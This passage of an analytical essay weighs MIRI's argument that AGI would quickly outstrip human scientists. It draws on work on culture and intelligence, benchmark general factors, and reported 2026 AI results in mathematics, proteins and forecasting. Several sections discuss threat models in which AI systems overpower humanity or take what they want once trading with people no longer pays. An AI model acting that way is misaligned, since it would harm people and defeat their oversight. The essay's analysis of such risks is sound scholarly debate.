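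About two-thirds of the gap on social tasks comes from the social learning scale, which consisted of three problems that a human demonstrated. The researchers acknowledged that people had designed and administered the tests, but reported that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect from using a human partner instead of another ape. The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) objected that the experimenters spoke when giving the tasks to the children, and guessed that the children would have done much worse in silence. That guess doesn't settle the question, but the objection is reasonable because only one group understood language.

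The children's age matters more for claim B. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. Henrich stresses that people get much smarter between two and a half and 25, while apes do not. He attributes this to what people absorb from their culture, but it could equally be because a large brain takes two decades to mature. Testing children before school removes much of the influence of culture, but it also misses any inborn ability that develops later. By the time that ability appears, the child has had years of teaching.

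Some researchers favour the view that human intelligence arose from a greater capacity to handle information. "Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity", a 2024 paper, is included in CARTA's *Intelligence*, a list of publications kept by a research centre on human origins. If that capacity is the main difference between people and apes, Soares's list of insights could be very short, because engineers already know how to build bigger systems.

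### Brains and culture need each other

Amundsen's two winters with the Netsilik are as good an example of human intelligence as of culture. He learned techniques that had taken generations to develop, and he did so as an adult and in a foreign language. No chimpanzee could have done that, however long it had. A culture accumulates only among creatures that can learn its techniques, use them when circumstances change, and occasionally improve them.

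Larger brains are an important part of Henrich's own theory. As techniques improved, individuals who could learn them had an advantage. This favoured larger brains, which could hold still more techniques. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) say in *What Makes Us Smart?* that the human lineage gained 56 billion neurons in about two million years, and that natural selection favoured the extra neurons because they helped people learn from and teach others, rather than solve problems alone. But an ability can be useful for much more than the task it was selected for. Humans can do astrophysics, for example, even though their ancestors' brains grew for other uses, whether hunting or copying better hunters.

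Henrich also argues that culture can produce good techniques without much reasoning. If people copy whoever is healthiest and most successful, these techniques spread even when nobody knows why they work. Traditional maize recipes in the Americas include wood ash, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. The cooks told researchers that adding ash was just their custom. People may well have learned to prepare nardoo in this way. But the premise is about work like developing the atomic bomb, where this explanation is much less plausible because physicists worked out that a chain reaction was possible before anyone had produced one.

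History is also evidence against attributing human dominance to the brain alone. Boyd and colleagues write that people who behaved in modern ways were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago. By 5,000 years ago, people had reached nearly every habitat on land without science. If modern science is about 400 years old, people have had it for less than 1% of those 70,000 years. Roughly modern brains did not produce science by themselves, though they were evidently enough once other conditions held, such as writing, large populations and spare food.

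So claim B is half right, provided that general intelligence includes the ability to learn from others. The human brain explains why people rather than chimpanzees built up a culture, but not why people today are so much more powerful than people 50,000 years ago. Soares gives refrigerators, cars and cities as examples of what intelligence does for people, but refrigerators and cars are products of the last few centuries.

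### A machine with the library

If a few insights made individual minds powerful, engineers who found them could expect to build a powerful machine soon afterwards, and perhaps a much more powerful one after a few further insights. The cultural account gives less reason to expect a leap just above the human level. Our ancestors may have gained so much because they crossed a threshold at which knowledge began to accumulate. People have already crossed it, and there may not be another like it just above our level.

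The cultural account offers little reassurance about AI, because a machine that can read our culture doesn't have to spend 70,000 years building its own. Developers can also copy a trained AI system with everything it has learned, whereas people have to teach each new student. Grace accepts much of this, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She points out that people pick up some knowledge from habits and from physical things such as factories rather than from writing. But she expects AI systems to be able to learn from those sources too, if people give them the same opportunities.

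Her main objection is that such a machine would be up against people who draw on far more than their own intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from everyone who lived between them, and from the institutions that let him trade and communicate with strangers. An AI with human-level intelligence but without those advantages would be in Alice's position.

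Grace argues that an AI twice as smart as any person would get a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat smarter than one person therefore shouldn't be expected to outdo a project of that size. Its power would also depend on what society let it do, including whether it could own property or keep what it earned. She makes an exception for problems where adding people doesn't help. If no human can solve a certain mathematical problem, the first AI to solve it surpasses both the best mathematician and all of humanity.

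Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that developers will not stop at slightly superhuman systems, so whether such a system could take over is the wrong question. Developers will keep building more capable systems because people want things that are very hard to achieve and because rivals raise the standard for one another. For example, a political campaign whose opponent uses a powerful AI to win votes will want a better one. At some point, they argue, people will give AI systems tasks that are harder than overpowering humanity.

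This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Grace has shown that AI is safe in the long run, a claim she doesn't make. It helps Bensinger less, because his deduction requires dangerous capabilities within about five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI. The level of capability needed to overpower humanity may also rise in the meantime, since, as Grace notes, people will have the latest AI tools too.

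Soares responds more directly to the worry about a whole civilisation. In the MIRI essay he writes that people coordinate more slowly and less well than distributed software could. An AI would have reason to trade with us only while trade brought it more than taking what it wanted. Grace's comparison is consistent with this, because she is sceptical of one machine or a few but says that a group of AI systems could make great progress if together they were more capable than a large number of people. No single early human outcompeted the other animals either. With enough computers, a developer could match the Manhattan Project in numbers by running a hundred thousand copies of a system that does the work of one good scientist.

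Those copies might not be equivalent to a hundred thousand scientists. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that a population's inventiveness depends on its size and on how varied its members' knowledge and ways of thinking are. They also think that too much contact can slow innovation, because everyone adopts an early solution before anyone has developed a better one. Copies of one model would be extremely well connected and, unless their developers deliberately varied them, would tend to produce the same ideas and make the same oversights.

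## Do AI systems have this generality, and do they soon pass human scientists?

A developer who runs a hundred thousand copies of an AI system gains little unless each copy can do a good scientist's work. Claim C depends on whether AI systems have abilities that broad, and on how quickly systems with such abilities surpass people.

### One factor behind the scores

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Researchers can treat each model as a pupil and each benchmark as an exam, and look for a general factor as Spearman did in students' marks. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, so most pairs of benchmarks rank the models similarly. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark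 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half of the variance in a related dataset to the first principal component. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a stronger factor, explaining 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

Those figures are at least as high as those for people, so the scores are tidier than Bensinger saw reason to expect in his 2015 reply to Davis, written for MIRI.

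Some of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing models released at different times. Suppose three old models score 5, 10 and 15 on a mathematics test and 15, 10 and 5 on a coding test. Three new models score 85, 90 and 95 on mathematics and 95, 90 and 85 on coding. Within each generation, the better a model is at mathematics, the worse it is at coding, and the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.98, or 0.54 by rank, because the new models beat the old ones on both tests. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its data, where one benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

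In *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to remove the effect by fitting a straight-line time trend to each benchmark and analysing what was left over. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that did well for its date on one benchmark usually did well for its date on the others.

Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He takes this as a sign of growing specialisation, though he calls his results provisional. They are very provisional, because scores from four models can't contain more than three components,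 so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are noise. Models that came out close together also differ less in overall ability, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks even without specialisation.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world.

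AI has gone through periods of narrow ability and periods of more general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and soon beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks.

Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models from Anthropic. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefit apparently didn't carry over to mathematics. However, this component barely stood out from what random data would produce. Stronger evidence is that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be odd if a single ability determined performance on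 every task. This isn't decisive either, because training on one industry might also help with others.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. When he built a statistical model that treated size separately from capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. This is a problem for measuring a model's abilities, which was his aim, but much less of a problem for claim C. If making a model bigger raises every score, that is close to what the deep explanation predicts. But companies that can afford bigger models can usually also afford more varied training data, which may be another reason the scores rise.

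In the contingent world, developers might still build AGI, but one skill at a time. Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving across the board as long as investment pays for it, with progress in one skill doing little to improve others.

Since Soares and Yudkowsky measure generality by how much a mind can learn, a test of learning is more relevant than any set of fixed scores. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which a model plays the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. A single board game is a small sample, but earlier models clearly lacked the ability to improve with practice.

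A strong general factor can also hide odd gaps in ability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. People struggled mainly to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had a full record of past moves, yet several still did badly when the boxes appeared as a picture. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text with no new information. Those models are now old, but their errors differed in kind from people's, not just in number.

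### Why Bensinger expects a quick overtaking

In the 2023 post for MIRI, Bensinger notes that within a year AI went from being unable to beat the worst professional Go players to being unbeatable by the best. He expects science to go the same way, because he sees nothing special about the human level. Evolution never selected people for scientific ability, beyond traits such as telling four objects from five, and mathematicians have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. People can hold very little in working memory, whereas a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures at once and find the connections between them. Software also gets better with more computing power. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, a developer who has just trained one can run many copies.

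Bensinger claims that several of these advantages would each be enough to keep AI from staying near the human level for long. He adds that even the slower scenarios of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, don't involve much time between human-level scientific ability and superintelligence. As Bensinger understands him, Christiano was betting on decades between GPT-4 and human-level science.

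AI systems' abilities are uneven, which makes this argument stronger. A system matches scientists at all their work only once its *weakest* relevant ability reaches human level, and by then many of its other abilities will be far above human level. STEM-level AGI would therefore probably be superhuman in important ways when it arrived. But the unevenness also means there is an earlier period in which AI is superhuman at some parts of science and poor at others, and people can use those systems to prepare.

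Davis doubted that such advantages would add up to much power. He argued that elephants have larger brains than mice but aren't superintelligent by comparison, and that squirrels are faster than turtles but don't dominate them. As for speed, he wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time". Replying for MIRI, Bensinger said that the possible gap between machines and people is vastly larger than any gap between mammals. He cited Bostrom's estimate that a speed-up of at least a millionfold over the human brain is physically possible, partly because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals.

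A mind a million times faster than ours would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day, and 250,000 years in three months. Bensinger compares this advantage to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. The millionfold speedup is an estimate of what physics allows, though, and no existing AI system thinks anywhere near that fast.

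Bensinger also points out the main limit on this argument. If a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking, and people would find it easier to monitor the AI's progress. A project that needs nine months of thought and one month of experiments would still take a month if thought were sped up a millionfold, so it would go ten times faster. If thought and experiments took five months each, the project would go only twice as fast. More copies of the AI wouldn't help if they all had to wait for the same accelerator.

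So "any one advantage suffices" is right if it means that a machine with one advantage, and equal to people in everything else, would outperform them. It doesn't follow that the machine would do *vastly* better, as Bensinger predicts. Speed and memory should help most in fields that need no experiments, so mathematics is the obvious place to look for their effect.

### Ten months in mathematics

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI to be "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. In June the best model solved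 six or seven of ten research-level problems. Howlett (2026) treated this as a mediocre grade in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, highlights a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is intractable. Another result established that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement bearing on the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean.

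Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The next day, OpenAI proved that the exponent for multiplying large matrices is exactly 9/4. This required showing that no faster method can exist, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

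In about ten months, AI went from the level of a good math contestant to well past the best living mathematicians at solving problems that people have already stated. This closely resembles AlphaGo's quick rise past the best human Go players, and it is the best evidence so far for Bensinger's forecast.

It is less clear that AI can do *all* of a mathematician's work. People posed the famous problems it worked on. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper on it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. She complained that it cited irrelevant work and invoked earlier results without explaining why they applied. When Aaronson wrote about the October release, people had understood hardly any of the proofs. Moshkovitz imagined a future in which mathematicians supply the vision and AI helps check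 and carry out their ideas. That division of labour may not last, but choosing good questions and explaining the answers are part of a mathematician's work.

### Proteins and forecasts

OpenAI moved its general-purpose models into biology in November. Its paper *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code, and reports laboratory evidence that some of the designs bind to their targets. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins in the first experiment, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, compared with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program.

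In a second, more successful experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. On a computer-scored design test, OpenAI's latest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it.

The first experiment fits Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a specialist usually beats a generalist. But a model that also writes software and proves theorems was within a factor of two of a dedicated program, and its successor has overtaken that program on the computer-scored test. The disadvantage of being general seems to be shrinking. No AI in these results did a protein scientist's whole job, since OpenAI worked with a protein company on the laboratory tests and its model needed specialised programs for part of the design work.

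Forecasting tests judgement about real-world questions that no proof checker can settle, though it is not a hard science. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) had already described the spring result as a near-tie. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville reports a similar tie on a separate benchmark and reverses his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

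The bots closed most of a large gap with human forecasters within a year, as Bensinger would expect, but they haven't clearly passed them. People still took the top four places in Wilson's individual ranking. The change from spring to summer was too small to reveal a trend, so the data fit a brief pause in the bots' progress about as well as a longer stall. Even a long tie would be weak evidence of a general ceiling at the human level, because some events are nearly unpredictable and no forecaster, however intelligent, can do much better on them.

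### Which fields meet the threshold?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* had the words "Now in the AGI era" in its headline. Bensinger's checkable test is stricter, because it requires AI to do all the work of one hard science, including the experiments. In 2023 he also listed open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre among the things he expected only STEM-level AGI to automate.

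AI does not clearly meet this test in any experimental science. It comes closest in mathematics, which needs almost no physical work. Someone who waives the test's requirement for physical work there could reasonably say that AI has met the test or is about to. The main doubt is whether AI can choose worthwhile problems and build theories that people can use.

The order of events also tests one of MIRI's older predictions. In a 2021 comment that Bensinger quotes in the post for MIRI, Soares said that really good theorem proving and programming would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". Really good theorem proving now exists. If AI matches people across a laboratory science within the next year or two, Soares will look right, and mathematics will have been an early sign of a general ability. If mathematics instead stays far ahead for many years, its special advantages will look like the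 better explanation for AI's success there. A computer can check a proof immediately and with little computation, so developers can give a model endless practice with reliable feedback, whereas a biologist may wait weeks to learn that an idea was wrong.
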